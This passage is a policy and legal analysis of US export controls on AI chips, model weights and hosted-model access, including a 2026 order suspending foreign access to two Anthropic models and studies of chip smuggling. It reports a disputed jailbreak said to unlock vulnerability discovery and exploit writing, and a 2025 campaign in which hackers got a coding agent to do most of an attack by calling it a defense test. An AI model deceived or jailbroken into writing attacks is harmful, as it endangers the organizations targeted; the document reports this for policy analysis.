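The encryption precedent is weaker for closed models. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, so foreigners didn't depend on American copies. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips and a lot of money, so a developer that guards its weights well is withholding something scarce. The free speech argument is also less settled for weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody can read a list of 400 billion numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear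 whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections.

### ECCN 4E091

BIS created ECCN 4E091, the control list entry for model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the parameters of closed-weight models that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. That is about 2.8 times the training run described at the beginning, so 16,000 H100s would need six months to reach the threshold. Companies would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, and BIS would have refused it by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). However, BIS intended to let companies store American weights abroad under strict security conditions.

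Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing went into them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt. The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But the control would have narrowed whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a stronger open model. Regulators would also have needed a way to judge which of two models was more powerful, which is much harder than counting operations.

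The entry was better suited to keeping a closed model from a rival state than to stopping the amateur weapon-maker BIS described in the same rule. Such an amateur has little chance of obtaining closed weights and can download open ones without a license.

Some leading models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so ECCN 4E091 would not have covered them. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

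### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for AI developers to work with the government on releasing their most capable models. Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new model and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It then released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to prevent hacking and other misuse.

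At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses such letters to impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. Anthropic now needed a license before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

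Lutnick used the concept of a deemed export to extend the order to foreigners inside the United States. Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The order did not apply to US citizens and permanent residents, but it did cover, for example, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, even one employed by Anthropic.

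Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter in which he dropped the license requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the organizations as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, another AI developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

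Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after he imposed it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July. Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

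### Conflicting accounts of the trigger

In his first letter, Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but gave no specific reason for the order. David Sacks, who was no longer White House AI czar by then, gave the fullest account of the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

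In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a much smaller problem. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing before the release, some of it by the US and British governments, had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

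Other details come only from press reports. Reporters identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They also wrote that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them.

Sacks and Anthropic may have been describing the same demonstration. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker can use that finding as easily as a defender can. The important question is whether the technique also uncovered serious new flaws and produced working attack code. Sacks implied that it did and Anthropic denied it, and each had an obvious interest in the answer.

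### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control, each of which raises different legal difficulties: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the running model.

| Target | Whom a control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign staff and others who handle the file | Weights are plausibly "technology", but BIS was not enforcing its list entry for them |
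| Answers | Foreign users whose answers contain controlled information | The government must show which controlled item an answer helps to make or use |
| Access | Every foreign user | BIS had long held that using hosted software is not an export |

Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and treated access to them as a "release". Only a release of technology or source code counts as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that customers get neither, because they never see the model's weights, design or code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Its 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on remote use were still on its website in June 2026.

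The government's best reply is distillation, which means rebuilding part of a model from its answers. If a Chinese laboratory can do this, giving it access to a model is a little like giving it the technology. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing distillation to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs and people can't easily read. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for cutting off a person who asks ten questions a day.

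Rozenshtein suggests a chatbot's individual answers might be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument avoids the dispute over release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick didn't limit the order to particular answers or name any item they would help to make, and most questions people ask a chatbot don't concern controlled items.

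The letter's legal grounds were also narrower than the order. One was section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence in China, Russia and some other countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that ground against every foreigner. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Six days after the order, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), a congressional letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in that part of the act. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the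 law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The law firm Mayer Brown also sees the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS currently lacks the power to regulate remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes grant a power explicitly when it is unclear whether an agency already has it.

The Treasury's sanctions offices already restrict some cloud services for Russia, but they may not be able to restrict access to AI models in the same way. The emergency powers law behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

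No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm. The company might well have lost. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns that courts give the government wide leeway on national security, and notes that commentators had been too quick to predict defeat for an earlier Pentagon measure against Anthropic.

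### The case for acting quickly

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). If officials think foreigners can unlock dangerous abilities in a model, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later, because the developer can restore access in a day but nobody can take back an attack program the model has already written.

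Officials also had a recent example of state hackers using a hosted model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations and had it do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group got the agent to cooperate by telling it that the work was a test of defenses.

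That campaign gives good reason to worry about hosted models but little reason to restrict access by nationality, because spies who can deceive a model about their purpose can probably also open an account in an American's name. Such an account would not have helped in June, because Anthropic shut everyone out, but a lasting ban on foreigners would mainly block honest foreign users.

### Criticisms of the directive

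The government published no criteria for the order, so other developers couldn't tell what would bring a similar letter. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to trigger an order, almost no company could release a new model, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute with clear technical standards. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Brian Egan writes that BIS has often sent private letters about chip sales to particular customers, but never one this broad. He wants BIS to publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would resolve it.

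Some critics suspected that the order against Anthropic was a vendetta. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But two weeks later a second developer limited its release at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone, although they gave only Anthropic an order. A developer that saw Anthropic receive an order despite showing officials its model early might reasonably decide to show them less.

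The order also took the models away from people who defend computer systems, who must find flaws before they can fix them. Lutnick's exemption for organizations that protect critical infrastructure suggests that officials recognized this harm. Rozenshtein adds that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait two weeks for their exemption.

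Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They argue that these countries should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a control meant to protect American security could push allies toward Chinese technology.

As of July 2026, the fallback was much weaker for cyber work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 recent flaws in widely used browser software. The strongest closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. The result supports the government's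 belief that it was withholding something valuable from attackers, but it also shows how much allied defenders stood to lose.

### The position in December 2026

No entry on the control list now covers model weights as such, and the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is no longer in force. The older controls on particular users and uses still apply. For example, a company needs a license to knowingly send unpublished weights to a Chinese military intelligence unit.

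The November 2026 rule on remote access places controls on chips and related items, so BIS didn't need to claim that using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on remote use without entirely overturning it. An ordinary Chinese company can therefore probably use an American model over a network without anyone needing a license, if the developer accepts it as a customer.

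Lutnick withdrew the license requirement without giving up his claim that he had the authority to impose it, so other developers could still receive similar letters. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable route, in which BIS would publish technical criteria for all developers under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified. BIS would have to find a better measure of how dangerous a model is than the amount of computing used to train it.

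## Controls on particular harms compared with controls on whole countries

Controls on chips, rented computing and models are hard to sort into narrow and blanket ones, because a rule can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Governments can limit a control by item, use, user, country or quantity, and most rules combine several of these.

| Rule | Item | Use | User | Country | Quantity |
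|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military end-use rule, 2007 | Certain listed goods | Military | Any | China | Any |
| Entity List | Usually everything subject to the EAR | Any | Named organizations | Any | Any |
| US chip rule, October 2022 | Chips above a performance line | Any | Any | China | Any |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Chips above a line, some weights | Any | Depends on headquarters | Three groups | Quotas |
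| H200 policy, January 2026 | Chips within a performance band | No military or weapons use | Screened customers | China and Macau | Half of US sales |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chips above a line | All but recommender systems | Companies based in D:5 or Macau | Data centers abroad | Above 12 million TPP |
| EU surveillance control, 2021 | Surveillance products | Repression, rights abuses | Any | Outside the EU | Any |

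The Entity List applies to a narrow set of users but covers a very broad range of items, so a listed institute may need a license even for ordinary office computers. The 2022 chip rule covered a narrow range of items but applied to a broad set of users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 policy as a move from strict exclusion to "managed access". The policy uses all five limits at once.

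BIS also applies both country-wide and targeted controls to the same companies. In October 2023 it kept the China-wide license requirement for advanced chips and added 13 Chinese organizations that develop such chips to the Entity List, according to the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The license requirement kept these organizations from buying Nvidia's best chips, while the listing made it much harder for them to get foreign foundries to manufacture their own designs.

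### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 buyers in one country want 100 AI chips each, and 20 of them would use the chips for something harmful. Officials screen all the buyers, catching 16 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly stopping 49 (5 percent) of the 980 others.

This is a good screen, yet 49 of the 65 buyers it stops are harmless, because harmless buyers are much more common. It denies the harmful buyers 1,600 of the 2,000 chips they want. A blanket control denies them all 2,000, but it also stops all 980 harmless buyers. Moving from the screen to the blanket control stops four more harmful buyers and 931 more harmless ones, or about 233 harmless buyers for each additional harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harm is a better nuclear weapon, but probably not if the harm is much smaller.

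The example so far assumes that nobody resells chips. If 1 percent of the 931 approved harmless buyers, about nine of them, resold all their chips to refused buyers, the harmful buyers would get 900 more chips, and the screen would block only 700 of the 2,000 they want. If 2 percent resold theirs, the harmful buyers could get all 2,000.

Renting out chips has the same effect as reselling them. If each of the 931 buyers rents out two of its 100 chips to whoever pays, that provides the computing power of 1,862 chips, more than the 1,600 the screen was supposed to deny. The screen still denies chips to 49 harmless buyers.

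A blanket control can leak too. Suppose smugglers bring in 2,000 chips, which is 2 percent of what all 1,000 buyers want.

| Control | Chips denied to harmful buyers | Harmless buyers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, no resale | 1,600 of 2,000 | 49 |
| Screen, 1 percent of approved harmless buyers resell | 700 | 49 |
| Screen, 2 percent resell | 0 | 49 |
| Blanket, no smuggling | 2,000 | 980 |
| Blanket, smuggled chips spread evenly | 1,960 | 980 |
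| Blanket, harmful buyers get the smuggled chips first | 0 | 980 |

The last row shows the worst result for a blanket control, which stops every honest buyer without stopping any dangerous ones. This is plausible because an army or a weapons laboratory can often pay more than a hospital and may worry less about breaking American law. A blanket control works much better when the harmful project needs a large share of all the chips. If the 20 harmful buyers wanted 2,000 chips each, the same smuggling would meet only 5 percent of their demand.

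The example also assumes that a buyer needs chips to do harm. If one of the approved companies trains a capable model and publishes the weights, all 20 harmful buyers can use it, though they still need some hardware to run it.

### The 2007 rule on military use

BIS tried a narrow control on China well before the chip rules. In June 2007 it began requiring licenses for certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Exporting Commercial Goods And Technology To China* explains that the rule applied to a sale only if the product was on an expanded list and the exporter knew or had reason to know that it was going to a military use. BIS also wanted to encourage sales to legitimate civilian buyers, according to Baker Donelson's *New Rules for Export and Re-export Controls*.

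Civilian trade nevertheless fell sharply. BIS had planned to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the second group, the first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent in value. Their imports of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so they replaced only part of what they had lost.

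Military buyers alone can't easily explain such a large fall. State-owned companies made up a very small part of the sample, and most of the other firms were ordinary manufacturers. Liu and colleagues write that American exporters struggled to work out their customers' ties to the military, and that many avoided any sale that might get them into legal trouble. An exporter risks prosecution if it sells to a military buyer by mistake, but loses only a sale if it turns away an honest customer. In the invented example, nervous sellers may wrongly stop several hundred buyers instead of 49. BIS offered advance approval to trusted Chinese companies, called validated end users, but most companies couldn't meet the requirements.

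The narrow rule also seems to have encouraged Chinese firms to develop substitutes. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms increased their spending on research and development by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the controlled goods more than quadrupled, though from a very low base. The spending result is less certain than the patent result because it lost statistical significance when Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one. They did not measure whether the Chinese military received fewer of the goods, which was the purpose of the rule.

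### Listing supercomputing centers and other companies

When BIS puts a supercomputing center on the Entity List, it names the buyer, so the seller has less to guess. In 2015 it listed China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centers. This stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and its operators eventually used Chinese accelerator chips instead. In 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest using Chinese processors. Chinese engineers had begun that line of processors before the listing, so the listing can't be the main reason it existed. The listing did show Chinese officials that a center relying on Intel could lose its supply.

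BIS added seven more supercomputing organizations to the Entity List in 2021, including four national centers and the chip designer Phytium. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of listing on 182 Chinese firms and found that they filed fewer and less-cited patents afterwards. Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. Patenting also fell somewhat among unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields, so the harm spread beyond the named targets. The sample excluded research institutes, so the results don't show what happened at the supercomputing centers.

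*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts to estimate that a listing reduced revenue by 58 percent and employment by 33 percent on average, with no significant effect on solvency. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese organizations had enough data. The study required at least three years of accounts after the listing, so it would have missed firms that closed quickly. It also couldn't track new companies that listed firms might have set up to get around the controls.

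These large effects on business don't measure how much harm the controls prevented. A listed company can lose half its revenue and keep its military contracts, and a state supercomputing center can simulate a warhead without any revenue.

Several other studies reviewed by Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms became more innovative, which conflicts with the findings of Cao and colleagues. Another study in their review found that when BIS listed a Chinese company, the company's American suppliers stopped exporting to Chinese customers altogether. A listing can therefore also affect buyers that BIS never named.

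Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms to the list in a year, but it has added about 140 a year on average since then. Although each addition still names one organization, a list of more than a thousand covers a good deal of Chinese industry.

### Chinese military purchases before October 2022

The best public evidence on whether the narrow controls kept AI chips from the Chinese military comes from the military's purchase records. *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched 66,000 of these records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips, and the report found no contracts for high-end AI chips designed in China.

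The narrow controls had therefore not stopped the supply, although 97 chips is a small number and the military doesn't publish all its purchases. CSET concluded that controls on particular end users were probably not enough. Too many intermediaries could sell the chips, and the military often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips themselves.

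CSET also warned against an embargo on all AI chip exports to China, which it thought would alienate partners in the region and endanger the American chip industry. It preferred controls based on a chip's technical features, with the support of allies. Four months later, BIS set controls based on technical features but applied them to every buyer in China, which came close to an embargo on the most powerful chips.

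### Chinese military purchases since then

China's military kept asking for American chips after the rule took effect. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies. He found that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end access. Military buyers came to rely more on intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing, and suppliers often put American chips inside servers described as Chinese.

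Between 2019 and 2025, military units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800, according to The Wire China. A brief by the think tank FDD (2026) reports that the units that wanted Nvidia chips included some that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or design war games. It also reports that the military runs a growing share of Huawei processors.

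A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted and a contract shows what a supplier promised, but neither proves that the chips arrived. The records also can't be used to compare access before and after October 2022, because the studies cover different years and search for different things. A fall in published requests could mean that the controls worked or that units had become more secretive. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick (2026) reviewed thousands of AI-related notices from the previous three years, but they say their evidence can't show how widely the military uses American chips.

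Some of the requests they found were small. In May 2025 a military laboratory wanted 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. A blanket control on a country of 1.4 billion people is unlikely to stop a determined buyer from getting two servers, just as it fails in the invented example when harmful buyers get the smuggled chips first. In July 2024 another unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips, which didn't require obtaining any chips.

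A blanket control probably has more effect on civilian models, the military's other source of AI. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others to perform tasks such as commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, practicing cyberattacks and producing propaganda. A control on military end use would not normally have stopped DeepSeek from buying the American chips it used to train V3, and once the company published the weights, the military could use them without its permission. A blanket control can slow the training of such models by causing a country-wide shortage of chips.

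Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, is more cautious about how much this would achieve. Some military AI, especially for recognizing objects in images, doesn't need advanced chips, and Bresnick sees export controls as a way to gain time for the Pentagon. None of the procurement studies measures how much a shortage of chips has delayed a military system.

### Surveillance companies and Xinjiang

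In October 2019 BIS used the Entity List against a harm unrelated to weapons, listing 28 Chinese organizations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in the far western region of Xinjiang. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they were the region's public security bureau, 19 agencies under it and eight companies, most of which made surveillance products. The companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition company Megvii. The Commerce Department said all 28 had been implicated in "mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance", according to Fortune (2019).

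BIS chose these users because of a specific abuse, but the listing covered their whole business. American parts for Hikvision required a license whether they were for a camera in a Shanghai parking garage or one outside a mosque in Xinjiang. Fortune (2019) wrote that slowing China's AI industry was a desirable effect for the Trump administration and American competitors. It also reported that many of the companies had prepared for the listing, and that Hikvision claimed to rely little on American parts.

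Hikvision's later results fit that claim. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion renminbi in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021, though the listing may have kept it from growing faster. Wang reports in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* that BIS later listed five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang and confirmed that protecting human rights worldwide was a reason for listing organizations.

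None of these figures shows whether the police in Xinjiang watched or detained fewer people. Finding out would require knowing what equipment the police had and how they used it, and estimating what they would have bought otherwise. Chinese surveillance of ethnic minorities and dissidents still relies on advanced AI chips, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a brief from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. So the listings have not ended the harm, though they may have made the equipment worse or more expensive. They also kept American companies from knowingly supplying it, which has some value even if the police found other suppliers.

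### The European control on surveillance exports

The European Union has gone further than the United States in basing a control on harmful use. Its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation covers listed surveillance products, such as systems for intercepting phone calls. Under its catch-all clause, an exporter also needs a license for an unlisted surveillance product if the authorities tell it that the product may be used for repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. National officials must consider the destination country's human rights record when they judge an application.

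EU countries rarely refuse applications to export surveillance products. In 2024 they received 320 applications, approved 293 and denied 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Denials made up about 4 percent of decisions, down from about 6 percent in 2023, when EU countries approved 330 applications and denied 20.

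A low refusal rate doesn't by itself prove that the control is weak, because exporters may not apply for sales they expect officials to reject, and many buyers may have a legitimate purpose, such as a court-approved wiretap. But individual cases give reason for concern. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) documents exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. Both recipients have a record of using such tools against critics. Human Rights Watch (2026) also obtained Bulgarian licenses for 2018 to 2023 that allowed the company Circles to export surveillance technology to Azerbaijan and Bahrain, among other countries. Some of those licenses predate the new regulation.

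In these cases the product had an obvious use and the destination government had a known record, so identifying the buyer was probably not the main difficulty. But the regulation requires officials only to consider the government's record, so they can still approve the sale after doing so. The European Commission told Human Rights Watch that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions".

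Nobody can tell from the public data how many abuses the control has prevented. Human Rights Watch argues that the Commission's reporting guidelines leave out the details needed to judge the control. The group asked all 27 member states for more information, with limited success. The Commission began its own evaluation of the regulation in June 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

Chips would be harder to control in this way because an H100 has thousands of uses, whereas a phone interception system has only a few, most of them involving surveillance.

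### The case for broad controls

One of the main reasons for controlling chips broadly is that they have many uses. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the stated purposes in its examples sound harmless. Peking University's health center wanted networking equipment for medical AI, and a maritime university wanted chips to operate a container terminal remotely. Minzu University, which serves ethnic minorities, wanted a facial recognition server for a "smart classroom".

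C4ADS lists a concern about each purchase, such as the maritime university's work for an institute owned by a state shipbuilder that makes warships. In its fuller study, C4ADS (2026) says that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. These ties justify questions, but they don't show that anyone misused the chips. A university can run a hospital and do weapons research on the same campus, so an official who reads "medical AI" on an application can't easily know where the chips will be a year later.

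Military-civil fusion makes it harder to draw up a list of dangerous users. In its 2025 study of Chinese military contracts for AI, CSET found that vendors outside the traditional defense industry had won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. According to Army Recognition, the study covered 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and identified 1,560 winning organizations, 338 of which won more than once. The other 1,222, or 78 percent, won a single contract, so if BIS had listed each supplier after its first contract, it would have been too late for most of them.

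The same study offers some support for narrow controls. CSET found that 11 of the 15 organizations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. BIS can identify organizations like these fairly easily, so a list would cover many of the military's main AI suppliers. But the small new companies it misses are also well placed to buy chips for someone else.

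### The case for narrow controls

A narrow control spares most harmless buyers if sellers don't panic as they did after 2007. That matters most for buyers with urgent civilian needs, such as hospitals and aid organizations. A narrow control may also be fairer, because a company can avoid a control on military work by refusing such work, but can't easily avoid a control on all Chinese companies.

Allies may also find it easier to support a control on a weapons program than one on their own companies. The Diffusion Rule left some of America's allies in its middle group, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel "bitterly" slighted. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) revisits her earlier argument that cooperation with other countries is vital to a targeted strategy on chips. The United States can apply its own law to many foreign-made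 chips, but it still needs foreign customs officers and police to find diverted ones.

Supporters of narrow controls also argue that broad ones push buyers toward substitutes. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the reaction to the June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Within days a Chinese company released a model that it promoted as available across borders, and Japan's Sakana advertised one as free of export control risk. These companies saw a chance to win customers, but their advertising doesn't show how many customers switched.

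The evidence on the 2007 rule weakens this argument, since that rule was limited to military use and was still followed by more Chinese research and patenting. Bresnick adds that Beijing identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness over a decade ago and expects Washington to restrict them again whatever US policy is now. If so, narrower controls would do little to slow China's search for substitutes. A Chinese company that can still buy American chips has less reason to accept a worse product, but the studies of narrow controls don't show how much less.

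### Breadth and strictness

None of these studies separates the effect of a control's breadth (how many buyers and uses it covers) from the effect of its strictness (how likely officials are to refuse a license and how hard they work to enforce the refusal). In the invented example, the government could require all 1,000 buyers to apply for a license and then approve the 935 who pass the screen. The requirement would be as broad as possible, but officials would refuse the same 65 buyers as before.

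Liu and colleagues compare goods under a narrow control with goods outside it, and the Entity List studies compare listed companies with unlisted ones. Both designs can estimate the effect of a control, but neither includes an equally strict blanket control for comparison. The European figures have no comparison group. The October 2022 change is not much help either, because BIS made the controls broader and stricter at the same time, shortly before demand for AI chips soared.

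In January 2026, BIS eased its review of license applications for H200 chips but kept the license requirement. This change came closer to testing the effect of strictness alone, but the Chinese government then limited imports, so the number of chips that arrived depended on both governments' decisions.

Researchers could use the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule to test the effects of a control's breadth. They could compare two groups of Chinese customers that rent the same chips, sometimes in the same data center, when only one group needs a license above the threshold. They would need records of what customers used the chips for, which data center operators rarely publish.

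## How many chips leak: the estimates and their methods

For years Nvidia, which designs most of the controlled chips, denied that they were leaking to China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia still held that position in July, when the Financial Times found that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*).

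On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to an unofficial transcript, Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia sells to computer makers, whose machines then go to data centers and cloud companies, and that chips leak out along the way. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

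Huang did not admit that Nvidia had done anything wrong. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. But his beliefs don't settle whether Nvidia had "knowledge" as the EAR broadly defines it. The May 2025 denial was also hard to defend at the time. Singapore had arrested three people three months earlier over servers worth $390 million, and several newspapers had interviewed dealers in China who sold the chips openly.

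Hardly anyone now disputes that chips leak, but published estimates of how many range from about ten thousand in one year to well over a million in total.

### The main routes

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two main smuggling routes. In one, a shell company outside China buys a fairly small number of chips from resellers and ships them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, which buys many more chips directly from server makers, uses some of them and sends the rest to China.

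The scheme alleged in the largest criminal case resembles the second route. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that could not have stored or used that many. They allege that brokers took most of the servers to China.

C4ADS found smaller flows in trade records from 2023 to 2025. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It counted only shipments whose documents named the chips, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

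None of the estimates below includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data to use on rented servers there, so no chips entered China.

### Counting the known cases

The most detailed estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached these figures by combining two separate estimates.

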